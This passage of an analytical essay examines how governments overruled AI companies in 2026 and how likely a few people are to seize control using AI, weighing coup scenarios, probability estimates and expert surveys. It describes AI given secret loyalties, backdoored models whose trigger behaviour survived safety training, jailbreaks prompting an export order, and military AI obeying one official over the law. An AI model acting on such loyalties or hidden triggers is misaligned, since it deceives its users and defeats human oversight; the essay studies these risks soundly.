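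Hegseth dropped Anthropic as a supplier but never got what he had asked for, which was Claude without the two restrictions. Anthropic kept the restrictions and lost Pentagon work. It told the court that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, yet it had enough other customers to go public in November. These events fit Taggart and Schindler's thesis well, especially since OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. But the government only threatened to conscript Anthropic, and the company survived after refusing.

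### Two withdrawn models and a "voluntary" scheme

The Commerce Department had more success in June. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Officials then reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). That Friday, the department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

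The department lifted the order on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). By then Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards, and both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic wanted to sell the models, while the government wanted them off the market until they were safer. The government got its way almost at once, but it might not have done so for long. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* takes the reversal as a sign that such a ban is hard to maintain while other developers offer similar capabilities.

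The government's method drew more criticism than its aim. It used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, called this use of them "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that officials applied no formal test or agreed threshold. They apparently acted on Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. Amazon owns part of Anthropic but also competes with it, so the episode may show that a rival's tip can lead the government to take a product off the market.

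Ten days before that letter, Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models. Under the order, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, security agencies build a classified test of how well models can hack. They also design a framework under which developers may ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify and, if it is, may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order nevertheless creates a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which is what a mandatory scheme would need most.

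OpenAI's experience soon suggested that "voluntary" cooperation could involve government pressure. On 26 June, 24 days after Trump signed the order, the company confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to users the government had vetted. According to the analysis firm Stratfor, it did so under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", but thought that going along with it was the best route to a wider release. Anthropic's two models were still restricted at the time, as OpenAI must have known.

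The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The secrecy is the more serious problem, since outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

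California has taken a slower and more open route. On 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, it sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The case is undecided. OpenAI can read the accusation, answer it in public and appeal if it loses. Anthropic had none of these options under the June order. The suit also means that good relations with the White House don't protect a company from the states.

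### China, Europe and Australia

China overrules its technology firms faster than America does, and for longer. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities stopped Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, from selling about $34 billion of shares in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the following April, and Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and the founder of DeepSeek to a meeting of entrepreneurs, which suggests that the state still wants successful technology firms, but on its own terms. Ma's fortune did not let him defy the state, but no court or election restrained the state either, so his case will not reassure people who worry about unchecked power.

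The European Union has strong laws but enforces them slowly. The Commission opened its case against Google's shopping search in November 2010 and fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017, less than 3 per cent of its parent company's revenue for that year. Google's appeals ended in September 2024, nearly 14 years after the case began. European regulators move much faster when they can order a company to stop. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users. It reopened the service four weeks later, after making changes the authority had asked for.

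Foreign governments also depend on American firms more than Washington does. Sarah Logan, writing in Atal and colleagues, notes that Indonesia has moved its whole immigration service onto Amazon's cloud, and that even Britain and Japan run government services on American clouds. European attempts to build an independent cloud have failed so far, partly because European companies prefer the American providers. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs against countries whose taxes and rules hurt American technology firms. These threats could be a state promoting its national champions, as Taggart and Schindler would argue, or firms using a state's power, as Atal would, and the threats alone are not enough to tell which.

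Australia offers the best evidence for the political claim. In February 2021 Facebook removed news from its Australian service, which people relied on, because of a bill that would have made it pay publishers. The government responded by agreeing within a week to amend the bill, and Facebook put the news back.

| Dispute | What the government wanted | What happened | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
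| Pentagon and Anthropic | Claude for all lawful uses | Anthropic refused and lost Pentagon work | 3 days from ultimatum to ban; in court 9 months later |
| Commerce Department and Anthropic | No foreign access to two models | Anthropic withdrew both and added safeguards | 19 days |
| White House and OpenAI | GPT-5.6 for vetted users only at first | OpenAI complied | 24 days from the executive order |
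| California and OpenAI | To hold OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face break-in | Undecided | 4 months from break-in to lawsuit |
| China and Ant Group | Tighter control of Ant's finance business | Ant cancelled its share sale, and Ma later gave up control | 10 days; 26 months |
| Italy and OpenAI | Better privacy protection | OpenAI made changes | 4 weeks |
| European Commission and Google | Equal treatment for rival shopping services | Google changed its results and paid €2.42 billion | Nearly 14 years with appeals |
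| Australia and Facebook | Payment for news | The government amended its bill | About a week |

Governments were most successful when they only had to stop something. Every order to switch off a product or cancel a sale worked within days, but Hegseth could not force Anthropic to supply what it did not want to. So the sixth premise is false as stated, at least for a large state facing a single AI company. The 2026 victories are less reassuring about democracy, because a president's officials won them without a new law from Congress, and a court found some of the measures against Anthropic illegal.

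### Favourites, dependence and state power

Critics can answer that a government may punish one firm to favour another. OpenAI gained from Anthropic's ban, and in a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei blamed the ban partly on Anthropic's failure to support Trump. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which is different from favouring OpenAI. Nothing in her account suggests that Altman arranged the ban, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side. The pressure on OpenAI in June also counts against simple favouritism. If Trump does choose winners, he holds the power, not the executives. But each executive then has a stronger reason to court him with money and praise, and the public gains nothing from that competition.

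The more serious objection is that the government depends on AI firms. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude. In April, while the government was still defending the ban in court, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using an earlier version of Mythos. Officials evidently needed what Anthropic made. Yet Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, and OpenAI's deal proved him right.

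A government has less power over a company when there are no other vendors, as Musk's companies show. After Trump threatened to cancel their contracts in June 2025, officials reviewed SpaceX's work and concluded that the government could not do without most of it, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. Alina Utrata, another contributor to Atal and colleagues, argues that owners of infrastructure have power without needing to persuade officials. In her example, Musk cut off satellite internet in 2022 to thwart a Ukrainian attack. Musk says he refused a request to extend coverage. In both accounts, his decision affected a battle. The reply to the political claim therefore depends partly on the market claim being false. A government can overrule one of five leading AI companies, but if one company pulled far ahead of the rest, officials might find it as hard to do without as SpaceX.

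A third objection is that state control can concentrate power too. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a regulatory choke point built with good intentions will "inevitably become a tool of political power". "Inevitably" is too strong, since governments license drugs and aircraft without routinely using the licences against opponents. But the danger is real. A government could turn mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the uses Anthropic refused, on its own citizens, so in this dispute the company was also a check on the state. A lab and a head of government could also work as partners, with little to fear from each other. Just Security raises the possibility that the June executive order will strengthen the industry and the White House together.

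### Checks that don't depend on one president

Reformers propose four main checks. One is antitrust action, which can keep several developers in business so that a government can do without any one of them. It is slow, and it does not reduce private fortunes.

Licensing would write into law what the Commerce Department did in June. Congress would say in advance which models need approval, what test they must pass and how soon officials must answer, and a developer could appeal to a court. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the June order as further evidence that everyone involved needs a more stable system. The main risk of licensing is that only rich companies could afford to comply.

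A government could also fund public computing power and share it among universities, small firms and its own agencies. That would reduce their dependence on the large cloud companies, but existing plans are small. In 2025 the European Union proposed spending €20 billion on a few very large AI data centres, about a twentieth of what the five largest American technology firms spent on capital projects that year alone.

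Open-weight models limit both companies and governments, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. The Commerce Department could recall Fable 5 only because customers used it through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Relying on open weights as a check on the companies therefore means accepting that no licensing authority could withdraw a dangerous open model.

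That conflict supports part of the argument for combining reforms in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026). Lovén, a computer scientist at the University of Oulu, considers four proposals: open weights, public compute, running models on local devices, and building national AI industries that control every layer from chips to applications. He thinks each is necessary and none sufficient. He also claims that adopting only some can be worse than adopting none, because powerful companies and officials exploit whatever is missing. If a state requires open weights but provides no public compute, only the owners of large data centres can inspect the models properly. Providing public compute while the models stay closed makes whoever runs the programme the new gatekeeper. A public programme that had to use open models would avoid both problems.

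Lovén is right that these measures depend on each other, but his opinion piece offers no data. His examples show reforms that achieve little or transfer power to someone else, but they don't show that partial reform is worse than none. Open-weight models already give customers a cheaper alternative without a large public computing programme, and a public gatekeeper answerable to voters may well be better than a private one.

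Licensing fits his claim better, though he doesn't discuss it. A costly licence could protect the few companies able to afford it from new competitors, while making each of them depend on the goodwill of officials. For someone worried about oligarchy, that could be worse than no licensing. Lawmakers could avoid much of the harm by exempting small developers and requiring officials to publish their reasons for every refusal.

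## How likely it is that a few AI leaders take control

When governments overruled AI companies in 2026, they relied on officials who drafted the orders, judges who reviewed them and police who would have enforced them. AI executives rely on other people too, which is how OpenAI's staff were able to bring Altman back in 2023. In the most extreme version of the political claim, AI ends this reliance, and a handful of people come to control everyone else's future. Several researchers have estimated how likely this is, although nothing like it has happened before and so past cases can't provide a probability.

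### Why seizing power has always taken many people

In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) points out that dictators need censors, police officers, analysts and bureaucrats, any of whom may steal, leak or plot against them. The most capable generals are also the best placed to stage a coup, so dictators tend to choose loyalty over talent, and their states work badly as a result. In a democracy, leaders' need for help protects everyone else, because soldiers can refuse an illegal order and officials can resign or warn the public.

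Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could remove this protection. Forethought is a research group that works on the effects of very advanced AI, and the study covers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. Leaders who had such AI could replace their staff with systems loyal only to them. They could also give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve its users while serving one person. If they kept the most capable systems to themselves, nobody else could detect or resist what they were doing. Forethought thinks the people most likely to stage such a coup are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

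The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours notes in its profile *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Someone who could do work on that scale with AI would not have to convince so many people that the aims were acceptable.

Some experimental evidence suggests that secret loyalties are possible. An earlier profile, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. But those models had only learned a simple response to a signal, and serving one man's interests for years, in situations he had not foreseen, would be much harder.

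Gunitsky doubts that AI would free a ruler from depending on others. AI systems need engineers to maintain and retrain them, and a ruler can't judge the engineers' work. The ruler would replace thousands of unreliable officials with a few specialists who could delay a warning or change what he sees without his noticing. Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. For example, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre planned for Abu Dhabi, so the United Arab Emirates will depend on companies subject to American law.

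This objection holds only while AI needs human engineers. Gunitsky expects AI to need them for the foreseeable future, though a prominent AI researcher told him that this would soon change. The objection is also weaker for the head of an AI company than for a dictator, because the company head already employs the engineers and may understand their work. The engineers could still refuse to help him, unless he had replaced them too.

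A few people might also gain control without a coup. 80,000 Hours describes two other forces that could work alongside one. The first is money. Drago and Laine fear that a government that lives on taxes from AI companies may neglect its voters. The second is confusion, since people who rely on AI for advice may get answers that subtly favour its maker, and events may move too fast for them to organise. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines elections continuing, with voters getting richer and choosing whoever offers the most, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. This would be a full oligarchy, and it would be harder to recognise than a coup because no law would have to change.

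### The main routes and their obstacles

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November, gives the most specific estimates. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. Routes that depend on an AI company leader account for only about 8 per cent, and most of the risk involves a head of government. These figures all assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

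One of the two most likely routes is for an autocracy to overtake the democracies in AI. Its ruler already commands the army and faces no independent courts or free elections, so his main obstacles are abroad. He would have to catch up with American developers, who have far more compute than their Chinese competitors. He would then have to keep his lead while other countries still had nuclear weapons and strong reasons to sabotage his data centres. AI executives might gain nothing from his success, because a ruler who could dominate the world could easily control the company that built his AI.

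In the other main route, the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. The company has the AI, while the government has legal authority, an army and the power to hold back the company's competitors. Courts, legislators, voters and the partners' own staff could obstruct them, as could the partners' distrust of each other. The danger would grow if the armed forces used AI trained to obey a particular official instead of the law, which 80,000 Hours calls a flawed command structure. Such AI would carry out the official's illegal orders, which soldiers could refuse.

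According to nonplus, the decisive obstacle for a company acting without a government partner is its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The conflicts of 2026 support this, since officials got models withdrawn within days. They are weaker evidence for a company that keeps its best models internal, because a government can't respond to a capability it doesn't know about.

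This reasoning applies to a company that has to overcome its government, which a company working with a president would not have to do. If the 8 per cent excludes such partnerships, the chance that some AI executive becomes one of a few rulers, even as a junior partner, is higher than 8 per cent.

A company could also try to become so rich that governments no longer mattered. Suppose it earned 1 per cent of world income, more than any company earns today, and doubled its income every year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent. It would earn half of world income after about seven years and 99 per cent after about 14. Governments would have that time to tax it, break it up or take it over. The example also assumes that no competitor catches up, although an AI company's lead now lasts only months.

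Taking over one country would not be enough on any of these routes. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government. Whoever seized one institution would still have to dominate the others. A dictatorship in a single large country could be catastrophic and still not count towards the 23 per cent.

The limit of 25 people also excludes most of what scholars call oligarchy. Jeffrey Winters would call a world run by 500 billionaires and officials an oligarchy, but it would not count here. The 23 per cent is therefore an estimate of the chance of something close to world dictatorship, and the chance of an oligarchy in the ordinary sense could be much higher.

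### What the numbers depend on

Multiplying each estimate by the chance that the two assumptions both hold gives a probability that doesn't depend on them. If that chance is 50 per cent, the 23 per cent estimate falls to 11.5 per cent and the 8 per cent estimate to 4 per cent.

| Chance that both assumptions hold | Fewer than 25 people in control | Through an AI company leader |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 6% | 2% |
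| 50% | 11.5% | 4% |
| 75% | about 17% | 6% |
| 100% | 23% | 8% |

The first row applies to someone who gives each assumption a 50 per cent chance and thinks they are independent, because the chance that both hold is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. The chance of both would be 50 per cent if, for example, superintelligence were 80 per cent likely this century and reliable obedience were 62.5 per cent likely if it came.

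These multiplied probabilities also leave out what could happen if an assumption fails. A small group might take control with AI that falls short of superintelligence, which would add to the total probability. If superintelligence arrived and obeyed no one, the main danger would be the AI itself.

Both assumptions are hard to quantify. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. Asked when AI would be able to automate all human occupations, the same researchers gave 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. Progress since 2023 makes both dates look late, but the 69-year gap between the answers to such similar questions shows that people don't hold these beliefs firmly. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have described internal models that are hard to control, so obedience isn't a safe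 assumption.

After the assumptions, the most important input is probably how quickly AI speeds up its own development. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30 per cent chance of very fast progress, and that a company leader then has a 20 per cent chance of taking control, compared with 3 per cent if progress is slower. The total chance is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 3, or about 8 per cent. If the chance of very fast progress is 60 per cent, the total rises to about 13 per cent, and if it is 10 per cent, the total falls to about 5. Two people who agree entirely about governments, companies and human nature could therefore reach estimates that differ almost threefold because they disagree about the pace of research.

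nonplus is open about how rough the figures are. The ranges around them are wide, and they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can expose an inconsistency, but it can't supply missing evidence. The ranking of the routes is more trustworthy than the percentages, because it follows from something anyone can check: heads of government already have armies and legal authority, and company leaders don't.

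### What 272 experts thought

A larger group rated a less precise version of the same danger. Late in 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The study ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. This method reduces the influence of famous or forceful participants and helps separate real disagreements from misunderstandings.

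The experts gave each risk a probability at every level of severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks if governments and companies carried on as they were. Even if both took practical measures to reduce the risks, the experts gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of being catastrophic. Only four other risks stayed above that level. Competition between developers was in the top five without such measures but did not stay above 10 per cent with them, so the experts apparently thought power centralisation was harder to fix.

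This result is not a second estimate of the 23 per cent, because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or rights on the scale of a whole civilisation. One expert could have been thinking of a costly monopoly and another of a dictatorship. The $100 billion threshold is only a quarter of what the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025. Saeri and colleagues note that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

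The percentages also look high taken together. Even with practical measures in place, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent. The risks overlap a good deal, so the experts may have thought the combined chance was lower, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. The study is good evidence that many specialists take concentrated power as seriously as weapons and cyberattacks, but it is weak evidence of how likely a takeover is.

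### The case that power will stay spread out

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case against forecasts of sudden change. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and adopting those products, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are strict. They also think companies will want to keep people in control, because AI that nobody can control is a bad product.

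If they are right, slow adoption makes a takeover harder. An AI with a secret loyalty can't take over an army that doesn't use it, and courts, journalists and competitors have years to notice that something is wrong. Gunitsky's evidence from China supports them, because even an authoritarian state struggled to impose AI on people with something to lose from it. A system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began abandoning it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it was monitoring.

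But a company can use its AI itself, first to speed up its own research, without waiting for hospitals and ministries to adopt it. Governments may also adopt AI quickly if they fear falling behind. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of the federal government's operations within two years, though Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably expect this plan to run late.

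Even slow adoption might not protect people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues, much as Carvalho does, that institutions may stop serving people once they no longer need them. It adds that this can happen gradually, as organisations that insist on keeping people lose out to those that replace them with AI. But this doesn't make it more likely that 25 people end up in charge, because in this account even the executives may lose control to the systems they run.

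The sceptics' second point, that competing labs will restrain one another, has strong evidence behind it today. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, accepts that the leading developers are only months apart, but worries that a lead of months would matter far more if AI greatly accelerated its own development. If the leader's research ran ten times as fast, a company three months ahead could make 30 months of progress at today's pace before the next company reached the same point. Its AI might then be so far ahead that neither governments nor other companies' systems could defend against it.

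The second company would start accelerating three months later, so the leader would have to turn its advantage into control very quickly. Designing weapons may take days by then, but building factories would still take time. Much therefore depends on whether the leader's AI already runs important parts of the economy and the armed forces, and so on how fast they adopt it.

Existing institutions are the third protection. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and 80,000 Hours grants that voters, journalists and powerful people will fight hard to keep what they have. It adds that people tempted to use AI for a coup could be put off by the risk that it might disobey or turn on them. Citizens can use AI too. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes how AI helps authoritarian leaders repress people, but also helps activists to organise and makes official corruption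 harder to hide.

Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that it is unclear whether checks that evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds" will still work against vast numbers of fast AI workers. The rarity of past coups is also less reassuring than it seems, because those coups all needed soldiers. Her argument shows that the historical record may not apply, but not that the institutions would fail, especially not if courts, legislatures and the press had AI as good as the executives'.

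Cotra would therefore require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outside inspectors checking both. Selling every internal model would stop one company from having the best AI to itself, but would also give more people access to dangerous models. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight could make a takeover by a company harder but one by officials easier. Since nonplus attributes most of the risk to heads of government, a reform that halved the 8 per cent could still raise the total risk.
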